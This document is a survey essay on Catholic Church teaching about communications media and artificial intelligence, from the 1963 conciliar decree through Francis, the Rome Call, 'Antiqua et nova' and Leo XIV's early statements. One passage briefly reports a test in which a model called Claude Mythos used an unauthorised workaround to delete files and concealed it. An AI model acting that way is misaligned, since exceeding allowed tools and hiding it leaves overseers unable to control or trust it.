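The bishops mostly treated these media as tools, which do good or harm according to how people use them (no. 2), so they assigned the duties to the users. Audiences should choose morally good programmes and heed the judgments of competent authorities (no. 9), parents should keep harmful material out of the home (no. 10), and journalists and producers should serve the common good (no. 11). The state should protect both freedom of information and the young (no. 12). But the bishops also noted that a medium can influence unprepared people so strongly that they hardly notice it,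 let alone resist (no. 4), which few other tools can do.

Paul Tighe, then secretary of the Vatican's media office, said in the National Catholic Register's *'Inter Mirifica' and the World of Communication* that the decree had invited Catholics to reflect on communication and not just do it spontaneously. In the decree, the bishops also asked for a yearly day devoted to communication (no. 18) and a fuller instruction on it (no. 23).

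The instruction, *Communio et progressio* (1971), has a warmer tone. It calls the media "gifts of God" that can unite people as brothers (no. 2). The Pontifical Commission for Social Communications, later renamed the Pontifical Council, looked forward in it "with confidence and even with enthusiasm" to communications in the space age (no. 187). The office still regarded the media as tools decades later. Its *Ethics in Communications* (2000) states that the media are not blind forces of nature and that people choose whether to use them for good or evil (no. 1). It assigns particular responsibility to those who control the media and decide their policies and content.

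### The digital world as an environment

Meanwhile, Church documents had also begun to treat the media as a place to enter. In the encyclical *Redemptoris missio* (1990), John Paul II called the world of communications "the first Areopagus of the modern age", after the hill in Athens where Saint Paul preached to the philosophers. He argued that the Church could not simply use the media to spread its message, because the media were creating a new culture with its own languages and habits (no. 37). The Pontifical Council for Social Communications quoted the Areopagus comparison in *Aetatis novae* (1992).

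The internet made this view more persuasive because people online don't just receive programmes, as television viewers do, but also work, shop, argue and make friends. The Pontifical Council for Social Communications' *Ethics in Internet* (2002) opens by claiming that the communications revolution is reshaping how people "comprehend the world about them" (no. 1). Seven years later, Benedict XVI called it absurd to maintain that the media are neutral, and added that stressing their purely technical nature in effect helps economic interests that want to dominate the market (no. 73).

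The popes' messages for World Communications Day, which the Church has marked every year since 1967, followed the same course. John Paul II devoted his 1990 message to computer culture and in 2002 compared the internet to the forum of an ancient Roman city. Benedict wrote in 2013 that the digital environment is "not a parallel or purely virtual world" but part of many people's daily experience. Francis called the internet a gift from God in 2014. In 2026 the International Theological Commission wrote that digital technology is "no longer just a tool" but a living environment (no. 33).

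Treating digital media as an environment rather than a tool affects who is responsible for the harm they do. If a teenager spends every evening scrolling on a phone and the phone is a tool, she has used it badly and needs more self-control. If the phone gives access to an environment, she may still need self-control, but it also makes sense to ask who designed the app, what behaviour it rewards and whether she could leave without losing her friends. The bishops' remark in 1963 about unnoticed influence already pointed this way, so the change was more a shift of emphasis than a reversal. The image of an environment has its own weakness, because it can suggest something nobody designed, like the weather, when companies build and own the places where people meet online and can rebuild them.

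### The Church online

The Vatican opened its website at Christmas 1995, and in November 2001 John Paul II sent out a document on the Church in Oceania from a laptop. Three months later, the Vatican's media office presented *Ethics in Internet* and a companion text. Beliefnet (2002) reported that the office's president, Archbishop John Foley, said all prelates must "become Internet-literate". The documents contained warnings about pornography, hatred, rumour and character assassination, but the Vatican (2002) text of the presentation describes the internet as an opportunity and a challenge, "not a threat".

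The companion text, the Pontifical Council for Social Communications' *The Church and Internet* (2002), tempered this enthusiasm by stating that there are no sacraments on the internet (no. 9). A Catholic can read about confession or watch Mass online, but must be physically present to receive absolution or communion. The Church would not treat a digital gathering as a full substitute for meeting in person.

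Foley's advice took time to reach the pope. In January 2009 Benedict XVI lifted the excommunication of Richard Williamson, a traditionalist bishop who had denied the extent of the Holocaust, and the decision caused an outcry. In a letter to the world's bishops that March, Benedict acknowledged that a look at the internet would have revealed the problem early, and promised that the Holy See would pay more attention to the internet. In November 2012 the USCCB (2012), the conference of US Catholic bishops, explained on its media blog that the words "and the like" in the Council's list of media now covered Twitter. Benedict joined Twitter the next month.

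Francis brought these ideas together in *Christus vivit* (2019), a letter to young people that followed a synod on youth. Drawing on the synod's final document, he wrote that people now live in a digital culture rather than just using instruments of communication, and that this culture affects how they understand themselves and others (no. 86). He valued the web as a place for dialogue and access to information (no. 87). He also described it as a place of loneliness, manipulation and violence (no. 88), where large economic interests exercise subtle control and closed circles spread false news (no. 89).

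Francis's example of a better way to live online was Carlo Acutis, an Italian teenager who built a website about Eucharistic miracles and died of leukaemia in 2006, aged fifteen. Francis wrote that Acutis understood how advertising and social networks can make people passive and addicted to buying, and used the same technology to communicate his faith (no. 105). Leo XIV declared him a saint in September 2025.

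## Vatican statements on AI under Pope Francis, 2016 to January 2025

Vatican officials began regular talks with AI developers several years before any pope wrote about the technology at length. In 2016 they invited prominent technologists to Santa Maria sopra Minerva in Rome, the church where a Catholic tribunal had made Galileo renounce his astronomy in 1633. The meetings became annual, took the name Minerva Dialogues and remain closed to the public. In his *Address to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), Francis said that scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers met with Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists.

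Elias Wachtel, who interviewed several participants for The Atlantic in April 2026, reports that a French priest, Éric Salobir, helped found the dialogues. Salobir went to California to approach Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who calls himself a "mystical atheist", and Hoffman has since recruited other AI executives. Hoffman remembers thinking, during a discussion about criminal sentencing, that AI might eventually make better judges than humans. A Catholic participant asked, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" That objection would apply even if AI passed better sentences, because it concerns who may pass them.

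Wachtel suggests that both sides also met out of self-interest, with technology companies wanting to look serious about ethics and the Church wanting to recover influence it had lost through scandal and falling attendance. It is hard to know what the dialogues changed, because most of the public evidence comes from people who took part and thought them worthwhile.

At a Vatican conference in September 2019, Francis publicly warned executives from Facebook, Mozilla and other companies that technologies such as AI could lead to a new "form of barbarism" in which the strongest prevail over the common good (Reuters, 2019).

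### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

Five months later, on 28 February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. Rome Call's *The call*, a summary on the initiative's website, sets out six principles:

- **Transparency:** everyone must be able to understand AI systems.
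- **Inclusion:** the systems must not discriminate against anyone.
- **Accountability:** someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.
- **Impartiality:** the systems must not follow or create biases.
- **Reliability:** AI must be reliable.
- **Security and privacy:** the systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

These principles can be very demanding or very loose, depending on how strictly one reads them. Taken literally, the first would rule out most modern AI, since even the engineers who build large neural networks often cannot explain a particular result. The signatories also want AI whose "sole goal" is not profit or the gradual replacement of workers. A company that replaced half its staff to raise profits and improve its service could claim to meet that condition.

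The Rome Call has steadily gained signatories. Representatives of the Abrahamic religions signed at the Vatican in 2023, according to IBM. The network company Cisco joined in April 2024, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park on 10 July 2024, according to the Vatican (2024). The chipmaker Qualcomm followed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce that October. In the newest agreement on the Rome Call website, dated November 2026, the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace promised to cooperate on AI ethics.

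There is much less evidence that signing the Rome Call changed what companies do. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* pointed out that such principles were already common in company codes, including Microsoft's, and reported the criticism that companies adopt voluntary codes to keep governments from regulating them. A wider review, *Ethics of AI* (2021), found that ethical principles for AI had seldom been put into practice and that developers lacked tools for applying them. The review covers AI principles in general, so it cannot show that the Rome Call failed, and no published study seems to have compared a signatory's conduct before and after signing. The visible results are more signatures and a series of conferences, including University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a summit held with IBM in 2022. The Rome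 Call has probably done more to bring religious leaders into the discussion than to change any company's products.

### The call for a treaty

Francis welcomed the Rome Call but did not think voluntary commitments were enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he wrote that it is not enough to presume designers will act ethically. He wanted institutions to examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected (no. 2), and he urged countries to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI (no. 8).

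Francis left the contents of the treaty to others, but he wanted it to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor to have a voice in debates about regulation. He did not propose an enforcement body or explain what should happen if a leading AI power refused to join, which is usually the hardest part of arms control.

Francis wanted regulation because he expected AI systems to help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum, and he worried that errors would multiply because fewer people would stand between the system and the applicant (no. 5). If one bank clerk is prejudiced, for example, an applicant can try another bank, but that may not help if every bank uses the same program. He also asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapons, because an autonomous weapon can never be morally responsible (no. 6).

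Pope Francis preferred to speak of "forms of intelligence" in the plural. He thought each system could imitate only certain functions of human intelligence, and he called the gap between such "fragmentary" systems and a person unbridgeable (no. 2).

### Francis at the G7

On 14 June 2024 Francis spoke about AI to the G7 leaders in southern Italy. His prepared text, published by the Vatican as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), describes AI as "a true cognitive-industrial revolution". Francis made this comparison almost eleven months before Leo XIV did, and John Paul II had made a similar one about automation in 1981.

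Francis used the phrase only in passing. He expected this revolution to help create a new social system, with wider access to knowledge, faster scientific progress and machines to do arduous work, but perhaps also greater injustice between rich and poor countries and between social classes. He did not mention Leo XIII or his 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum*. The comparison therefore predates Leo XIV, who added the explicit link to the encyclical.

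Much of the speech distinguishes a choice from a decision. Francis argued that a machine can choose among options by applying set criteria or statistics, but that a decision also requires practical wisdom about what matters, so people must always make decisions. He gave the example of a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts the prisoner's risk of reoffending from data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating.

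Francis objected that such data can contain prejudice and that people are "capable of surprising us". The first objection is serious, but human judges can also be prejudiced, and researchers can measure prejudice more easily in a program than in a person. The second is weaker than it looks, because an estimate of 70 per cent risk already allows for surprises. The case for a human judge seems stronger if it rests on the question from the Minerva Dialogues of whether a prisoner has a right to be heard by someone who can answer for the decision.

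Francis went further on weapons than he had in the peace message, asking governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. He said that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being.

His account of the technology was less reliable. He said that generative AI, which produces text and images, "does not develop new analyses or concepts" but rearranges what it finds. This is wrong as a general claim. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and nobody could have assembled those proofs by repeating existing ones. His statement may still have been a fair warning to students who copied essays from chatbots.

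Francis also called AI "above all else a tool", but said that no innovation is neutral and that neither users nor programmers would fully control advanced AI. These statements are hard to reconcile, and some Catholics reject the first. Michael Hanby, a professor at the Catholic University of America, told The Atlantic that AI shapes its users in ways they do not always choose. Earlier Church documents gave the same reason for treating digital media as an environment.

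### "Antiqua et nova"

Francis's longest official treatment of AI came seven months later, on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, when the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note of 117 paragraphs. The title means "ancient and new" and comes from a verse in Matthew's Gospel, though Commonweal suggests it also echoes *Rerum novarum*. The ethicist Alexander Filipović says the note summarizes earlier Vatican statements and also presents an overall view. Global Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) predicts that readers will come to see the note as the intellectual foundation of Leo XIV's encyclical.

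The two dicasteries begin with the word "intelligence". They argue that AI researchers define it by performance, so a machine counts as intelligent if it produces suitable answers, however it arrives at them (no. 11). They hold that human intelligence, by contrast, belongs to the whole person (no. 10).

To explain what this includes, the dicasteries take a distinction from Aquinas (no. 14). A person uses reason (*ratio*) to reach a judgment step by step and intellect (*intellectus*) to grasp a truth directly. Both are ways in which one intelligence works, and the dicasteries hold that intellect comes first, because an argument needs something to start from. A student checking a proof uses reason to get from one line to the next, but she also has to see that each line follows, which no further argument can do for her.

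The dicasteries hold that body and soul form a single human nature (no. 16). Human intelligence therefore grows through sensations, emotions and social life, whereas AI has no body and learns from recorded data (no. 31). Human intelligence also grows as people learn with and from one another (no. 18). The dicasteries add that we can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working only with data can match (no. 33). They conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (no. 35).

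The dicasteries reason that only a human being can be a moral agent (no. 39), so the people who make decisions with AI must bear ultimate responsibility for them (no. 44). This includes users as well as developers (no. 46). The dicasteries admit that it can be difficult to say who is responsible when nobody can follow a system's workings, and that human control may weaken as systems learn more independently (no. 45). The rule is also hard to apply in practice. For example, a doctor who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day is formally responsible for them but may have no time to think about any of them.

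In medicine, the dicasteries welcome AI that helps with diagnosis or with reaching isolated patients (no. 72), but say that treatment decisions "should never be delegated to AI" (no. 74). They also reject using it to ration care mainly by cost or efficiency (no. 75). They fear that the rich will benefit most from preventive tools while others struggle to get basic care (no. 76).

*Antiqua et nova* describes similar possibilities in education, where AI can give students quick feedback and individual help within an existing relationship with a teacher (no. 80). It criticizes many systems for simply supplying answers when students ought to work them out (no. 82). It also calls for openness about the use of AI in schools and research (no. 84).

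The paragraphs on work return to the concerns of *Laborem exercens*. AI may create jobs and free people for more inventive tasks (no. 66), but the dicasteries claim that it often forces workers to keep pace with machines, erodes their skills and subjects them to automated surveillance (no. 67). They want AI to assist human judgment, not replace it (no. 70). They do not estimate how many jobs are at risk, so the passage mainly offers a standard for judging workplaces.

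*Antiqua et nova* repeats Francis's call for a ban on autonomous weapons (no. 100) and argues that such weapons make it easier to go to war (no. 99). It takes seriously some researchers' fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival (no. 101), but considers misuse by malicious people a more immediate danger (no. 102).

### The functionalist objection

The conclusion that AI is not a form of human intelligence is fairly modest, since few engineers would claim that a chatbot has the kind of mind a person develops by growing up with a body. The dicasteries go further, writing that AI can perform tasks but cannot think (no. 12), and that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would remain merely "functional" even if it appeared truly intelligent (note 10).

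Functionalists would dispute both. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a creature's life. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally causes and that makes someone wince, seek help and avoid the same injury in future. On this view, it does not matter what the creature is made of, just as an artificial heart really pumps blood. Functionalists would therefore say that a machine whose internal states did everything understanding does in us would understand.

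Some of the dicasteries' criticism does not apply to this view. They illustrate the view with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's (no. 11). But the test measures only outward behaviour, and many functionalists also care about what happens inside. They could deny that a machine understands anything if it merely looks up stored replies. The dicasteries also warn that comparing people too closely with AI may lead us to value them by the work they can do (no. 34). That may be a danger, but a functionalist can consistently believe that a newborn baby and a Nobel laureate have equal worth.

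The argument from the body is the easiest reply to understand, but it proves less than the dicasteries need. Engineers can put AI into robots with cameras and touch sensors, though a robot still does not grow up or fall ill. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Catholic belief that God and the angels know things without having bodies. The dicasteries say only that the human spirit needs a body for its "normal mode of knowledge" (no. 17). If that is right, human intelligence needs a body, but not every kind of intelligence does.

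They could give a better reply by appealing to the idea of intellect and arguing that a program handles symbols without grasping what they are about. The philosopher John Searle made a secular version of this argument in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers outside. Functionalists commonly answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

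Intellect is also hard to detect from outside. The dicasteries compare the medieval distinction with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking (note 18). Neural networks are very good at some fast tasks, such as recognising a face, so the dicasteries must mean more by intellect than quick recognition. They attribute it to the soul (no. 17). No future advance in AI could therefore disprove their claim, but readers who do not believe in souls have little reason to accept it.

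A secular reader may find the argument from experience more persuasive. Many non-religious philosophers think functionalism fails because a list of everything pain does still seems to leave out the fact that it hurts. But the argument shows at most that a machine could do what we do without feeling anything, which leaves open whether some machines do feel. It therefore supports doubt about machine experience better than it supports the dicasteries' unqualified claim that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy (no. 61).

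AI companies were still divided in late 2026 on whether AI models can feel anything. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. In October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. His view is close to the Vatican's conclusion but does not require belief in a soul. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he has also argued that models will become very hard to control if developers train them to think their welfare matters. That is a reason to be cautious about such training, but it is not evidence about whether the models feel anything.

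Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, went further than the company's official uncertainty when he described Claude to The Atlantic as a thinking, feeling entity that needs "moral formation". The same article recounts a test in which researchers asked a model, Claude Mythos, to delete some files but accidentally gave it no proper tool to do so. The model used an unauthorised workaround and did not disclose this, and the researchers found that it associated the deception with "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A functionalist would want to know whether this association does what guilt does in people, for instance by making the model more likely to confess or to behave differently next time. The dicasteries would answer that an emotion involves a whole person, including the body (no. 61). The finding does not settle the question, because a model trained on human writing could learn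 to connect deception with guilt whether or not it felt guilt.

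## Leo XIV's name and his first statements on AI, May 2025 to February 2026

Francis died on 21 April 2025, less than three months after *Antiqua et nova* appeared, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. According to *America*, a Jesuit magazine, the head of the Vatican press office, Matteo Bruni, told reporters soon after the election that the new pope's name referred to "men and women and their work, also in the time of artificial intelligence".

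### The reason for the name

Leo XIV himself explained his choice of name on 10 May, in an address to the cardinals that the Vatican published as *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025). He spent most of the address thanking the cardinals, mourning Francis and committing himself to priorities that Francis had set out in 2013, such as care for the poor and dialogue with the modern world. He said he took the name because he felt called to continue on this path. He had "different reasons", which he did not list, but he said the main one was that Leo XIII had "addressed the social question in the context of the first great ...". The social question was a nineteenth-century name for the poverty and unrest of industrial workers.

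He added that the Church's social teaching could now help people respond to "another industrial revolution" and to advances in AI. He said human dignity, justice and labour need defending against these new challenges. He did not explain how AI endangers any of them or mention AI again in the speech.

The wording leaves open whether AI is the new industrial revolution or only one part of it. The second reading fits an account in The Washington Times (2025), in which Fernando Chomali, a Chilean cardinal, recalled the pope talking at an informal dinner after the election about cultural changes involving AI, robotics and human relationships. On either reading, Leo XIV claimed that the Church has a teaching to offer during such a change, but he did not forecast job losses or call AI a threat.

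His other reasons for choosing the name are a matter of guesswork. The magazine America pointed out that Leo XIII had also opened the Vatican's secret archives to scholars, repaired relations with several governments and written eleven encyclicals on the rosary. Leo XIII also gave the rank of minor basilica to a shrine at Genazzano, south of Rome, run by friars of Leo XIV's own order, the Augustinians. Leo XIV visited the shrine on the afternoon of the speech.

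### What the headlines made of it

Winfield (2025), in the Associated Press report *Pope Leo XIV lays out vision for his papacy*, wrote that Leo had identified AI as one of the most critical matters facing humanity. That goes a little further than the address, in which he did not rank AI against other problems. FOX 13's *Pope Leo XIV identifies biggest threat to humanity* (2025), which used the same agency's reporting, went much further. It used "biggest threat" in the headline and "greatest challenge" in the opening paragraph, then the weaker "one of the main issues" in a later one. It also wrongly reported that he laid out his vision at the Genazzano shrine; he gave the speech at the Vatican.

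NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Reveals How AI Helped Choose His Papal Name* (2025) could make a hurried reader think that he used a chatbot to choose it. An AI-written summary on the same page repeated that AI had shaped his choice. Chow (2025) is more careful in *Pope Leo's Name Carries a Warning About the Rise of AI*, an article for Time, and interprets the name as a sign of concern for workers and human dignity, on the model of Leo XIII. The inference is fair, since anyone who talks of defending labour presumably thinks something might harm it, but "warning" is Chow's word and not the pope's.

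Six days after the address, at his *Audience with the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See* (2025) on 16 May, Leo XIV named three challenges of the time. USCCB's *Pope Leo to diplomats* (2025) quotes them as migration, the ethical use of AI and the protection of the Earth.

### Labour in the first speeches

Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for integral development, linked the pope's name to work. In USCCB's *With jobs disappearing, cardinal says he 'rejoiced' at pope's name choice* (2025), he described jobs as a critical issue for the Church and governments.

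Leo XIV came closest to this subject on 17 May, in a speech to the Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation, a lay body that promotes social doctrine. He credited Leo XIII with encouraging dialogue between capital and labour and between "technology and human intelligence" (Holy See 2025). The first part describes *Rerum novarum* reasonably well, but the second is generous because that encyclical hardly mentions technology. Leo XIV also repeated a list of present-day troubles from Francis, which included job insecurity, precarious labour rights, war, climate change and disruptive technology.

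In the same speech, Leo XIV said that social doctrine does not "claim to possess a monopoly on truth", either in analysing problems or in proposing solutions, and that knowing how to approach a social question matters more than having an immediate answer. Leo XIII had been readier with answers on matters such as wages and working hours, and someone who has just lost a job to software might prefer that kind of help. Still, Leo XIV's caution is easy to understand, since AI was changing every few months. He asked his listeners to train people in critical thinking, admitted that some in the Church are tempted to do the opposite, and said that poor people should carry social doctrine forward and not just be taught it.

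After May, Leo rarely mentioned work when he discussed AI. His June message to AI executives does not mention employment, and his July message to a UN summit includes "work" once, in a list of seven areas that AI is transforming. His first long document, the exhortation *Dilexi te* of October 2025, was about the poor. His audiences may partly explain this, since he was addressing technologists, politicians and influencers, not trade unions. Even so, anyone who expected a new *Rerum novarum* because of his name would have found little of it in these texts.

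### Children and the difference between data and wisdom

In June, Leo XIV's main worry about AI was its effect on the young. The Second Annual Rome Conference on Artificial Intelligence met on 19 and 20 June, with its second day in the Vatican's Apostolic Palace. Representatives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Palantir attended, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. In *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference*, dated 17 June, Leo XIV (2025) told participants that everyone was concerned about the possible effects of AI on children's "intellectual and neurological development".

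He cited no research on those effects, so the passage expresses a concern rather than a finding. Newsday (2025) kept the uncertainty by writing that AI "could" harm young people's development, but it added spiritual development to the list. Leo XIV's point about the spiritual side was different. He wrote that no generation has had such quick access to information, but that access to data is not intelligence, and that wisdom has more to do with recognising the meaning of life. He wanted older people to help the young acquire wisdom through an "intergenerational apprenticeship". For instance, a pupil can get an accurate summary of a war from a chatbot in seconds, but may still need a grandparent or teacher to help her see why it should matter to her.

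He returned to the subject of young people a few days later, at an *Audience with Members of Parliament* (2025) on 21 June. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the guests included Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and delegations from 68 countries, and that AI's effect on younger people was a prime concern of the speech. He told them that AI was a tool that ought to benefit people, "not to diminish them or even to replace them". Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV tells politicians that AI should serve human beings* (2025) quotes him more hopefully, saying AI would "certainly be of great help to society" provided that it did not undermine people's identity, dignity and freedoms.

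The new argument in this speech was about memory. *A Tool for Humanity* (2025), a blog post that collects his early statements on AI, quotes him as calling a machine's memory "static" and human memory creative and dynamic, able to join past, present and future in a search for meaning. The technical claim is only partly right. The numbers that a language model learns in training usually stay fixed while people use it, but developers can give it notes that it updates between conversations. His contrast depends more on the search for meaning, which better storage would not supply. He concluded from this contrast that our "personal life has greater value than any algorithm" (Shelton, 2025, *Pope Leo warns leaders about pitfalls of AI*). Few engineers would disagree, but the principle is harder to apply when a hospital or a welfare office uses an algorithm because it seems to serve people better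 than an overworked official does.

### Relationships online

On 17 June, Leo XIV told the Italian bishops that a person is "not a system of algorithms" but a creature, a relationship and a mystery, according to *A Tool for Humanity*. The theme of relationship became more important over the summer. On 29 July, in St Peter's Basilica, he told Catholics who spread their faith through social media and had come to Rome for the Holy Year that the wide adoption of AI would mark a new era for individuals and society. He said it was up to them to keep a culture formed by technology human (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Catholic Digital Missionaries*, 2025).

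Leo drew his practical advice from the Gospel story in which Jesus calls his first apostles while they are mending their nets. He asked the influencers to build networks in which friendship is real, nobody fixates on the number of followers, and no "bubble" drowns out the weakest. He said their work was "not simply a matter of generating content" but of bringing about "an encounter of hearts". This advice is hard to follow on platforms that rank posts by how much attention they attract, and he did not discuss what influencers should do when a gentler post reaches far fewer people.

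This is the first of the two speeches on technology that the International Theological Commission quotes at length (no. 30, note 38). The quoted passage is about how technology affects the way we understand ourselves and relate to God and one another. Just before the quotation, the Commission credits Leo XIV with describing a "new digital humanism", a phrase that does not appear in the Vatican's English version of the address. He called instead for "a culture of Christian humanism" that people had yet to build.

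He again addressed relationships in his message for World Communications Day, issued in January 2026, on the theme of human faces and voices. Watkins (2026) reported for Vatican Media on a conference about the message, which two dicasteries held that May under the title "Preserving Human Faces and Voices". The theme is relevant to AI because people recognise one another by face and voice, and AI can now copy both well enough to impersonate a relative on a call. The theme also extends the concern beyond the young, since a forged voice can deceive a grandparent as easily as a teenager.

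### From everyone's duty to the developer's

Leo XIV's account of who is responsible for AI became more specific over these months. At first he assigned responsibility to everyone, telling journalists in his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to Representatives of the Media* (2025) on 12 May that AI has "immense potential" but requires responsibility from each person "in proportion to his or her age and role in society". This implies that a schoolchild has some duty and the head of an AI company much more, though he did not spell out either duty.

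In the June message, Leo put more weight on the user. He repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and wrote that tools take much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who wield them. In the July message, by contrast, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, wrote on Leo's behalf that responsibility "begins with those who develop, manage and oversee" AI systems, and that users share in it (Parolin, 2025, *Message of the Holy Father*). The message went to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which the UN's telecommunication agency organised. The Dialog (2025) reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Vatican's representative there, read it aloud.

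Parolin also asked for regulation based on more than usefulness and efficiency, and for "coordinated local and global governance of AI". The message does not repeat Francis's stronger call for a binding treaty. Parolin reminded the summit that about 2.6 billion people still lack access to communication technologies.

The Geneva message is the other speech that the Commission quotes at length (note 39). In no. 31 the Commission observes that many people assume technology is only a tool, and so think it enough to separate good uses from bad ones. It then quotes the message, as a warning from Leo XIV, to show that the matter is more complicated. The message does say that AI raises questions about what it means to be human, but it does not reject the idea of AI as a tool, which Leo XIV had endorsed about three weeks earlier. He had qualified that endorsement by writing that tools take "much",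 not all, of their moral character from users, and he had told the journalists in May that communication creates "digital environments". He seems to have seen AI both as a tool and as something more, as Francis had.

Leo addressed developers directly in a message to the Builders AI Forum, held at the Gregorian University in Rome on 6 and 7 November. According to Zeale (2025), the forum brought together Catholic AI companies, investors and researchers. As summarised in InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV calls for orienting artificial intelligence* (2025), the message said that whatever human beings create participates in God's creative work and therefore has an ethical and spiritual side. If so, moral questions arise while engineers are designing a system, before any user can misuse it. This is a considerable step from his June message, which focused mainly on the user's intentions.

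### Marc Andreessen's post

On 7 November Leo XIV posted a shorter version on X. He wrote that the Church calls on everyone who builds AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", so that their systems reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life".

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sits on Meta's board, replied with a picture of a magazine interviewer looking sceptical. He later deleted it, but a Gizmodo editor had already seen it (Gizmodo, 2025). TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford, identifies the picture as a popular meme from an interview with the actress Sydney Sweeney, and notes that Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and Mistral. TORCH's impression was that Peter Thiel, another investor who has warned against slowing technology down, also seemed "rattled by the pope".

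Most replies to Andreessen were as brief as his post. Gizmodo found no clear pattern in them. Some Christians objected to the mockery of a religious leader, while others took the post as further proof of Andreessen's poor judgment. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accused their chief executives of treating any request as "a cardinal sin". One investor's deleted joke is weak evidence for that accusation, especially as several large AI companies, including Meta, had sent people to the Rome conference in June.

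Andreessen's picture contained no argument, but he had written earlier in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Leo XIV had not asked anyone to slow down, but discernment does take time. A company that spends three months checking a diagnostic system may keep it from patients who would have benefited, or may find a fault that would have harmed them. Leo XIV did not say how a developer should weigh these possibilities. His post also gives no way to tell whether a finished system reflects solidarity, whereas Leo XIII's rule that a wage must be enough to live on was much easier to check.

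## How "Quo vadis, humanitas?" was written and what it says about AI

The Holy See Press Office's *Audiences, 26.11.2025* (2025) records that Leo XIV received the members of the International Theological Commission less than three weeks after his post about the builders of AI. They were in Rome for their plenary session, where they voted for *Quo vadis, humanitas?*. According to Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV Calls on Theologians to Bridge Faith And Science* (2025), he asked them to discern the "new things" shaping the world, which echoes the opening words of *Rerum novarum*. By then the study was almost finished, and much of the work on it had been done before his election.

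### A project from Francis's time

According to the preliminary note, a sub-commission of nine theologians, led by the Spanish priest Javier Prades López, prepared the text. The sub-commission and the full Commission discussed it from 2022 until a unanimous vote in 2025, which led to its authorisation on 9 February 2026.

The subject dates from the start of that period, when Francis (2022), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis*, welcomed three themes for the Commission's new term: the Council of Nicaea, "some anthropological issues emerging today", and the theology of creation. He did not mention AI, and Catholic News Agency noted that he did not specify the anthropological issues. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days after the address. The Commission tied its work on the second theme to the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes*.

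In the same address, Francis encouraged the theologians to consult experts in other fields, including non-Catholics. The preliminary note names no outside experts. The sub-commission may have consulted some without listing them, but an engineer would probably have questioned several sentences about AI.

There is no sign that Leo XIV asked for the study or changed its direction. The International Theological Commission's (2025) document on Nicaea, produced in the same term, went through the same steps under Francis, from discussions that began in 2022 to a unanimous vote and Fernández's authorisation in December 2024.

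### What comes from Leo XIV

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" quotes speeches Leo XIV gave between May and July 2025 and cites his exhortation *Dilexi te*, dated 4 October. Its footnotes also say that the International Theological Commission consulted several websites on 19 August. The commission was therefore still revising the text within about two months of the vote.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" quotes Leo XIV's explanation of his name in the introduction (no. 4) and two of his statements on technology in Chapter I (nos. 30 and 31). It also quotes him on Easter (no. 145) and on the poor (no. 164). None of these quotations supports a main step in the argument. For example, the one in no. 30 ends a summary of what popes since the Second Vatican Council have taught about development, and the summary would make the same point without it.

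The Commission does not cite the speech closest to its own thinking. LaPresse (2025) reported that on 13 September Leo XIV told a seminar of the Pontifical Academy of Theology that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI is not enough. He said ethics needs an account of what a human being is. The Commission gives the same reason for concentrating on anthropology (no. 56).

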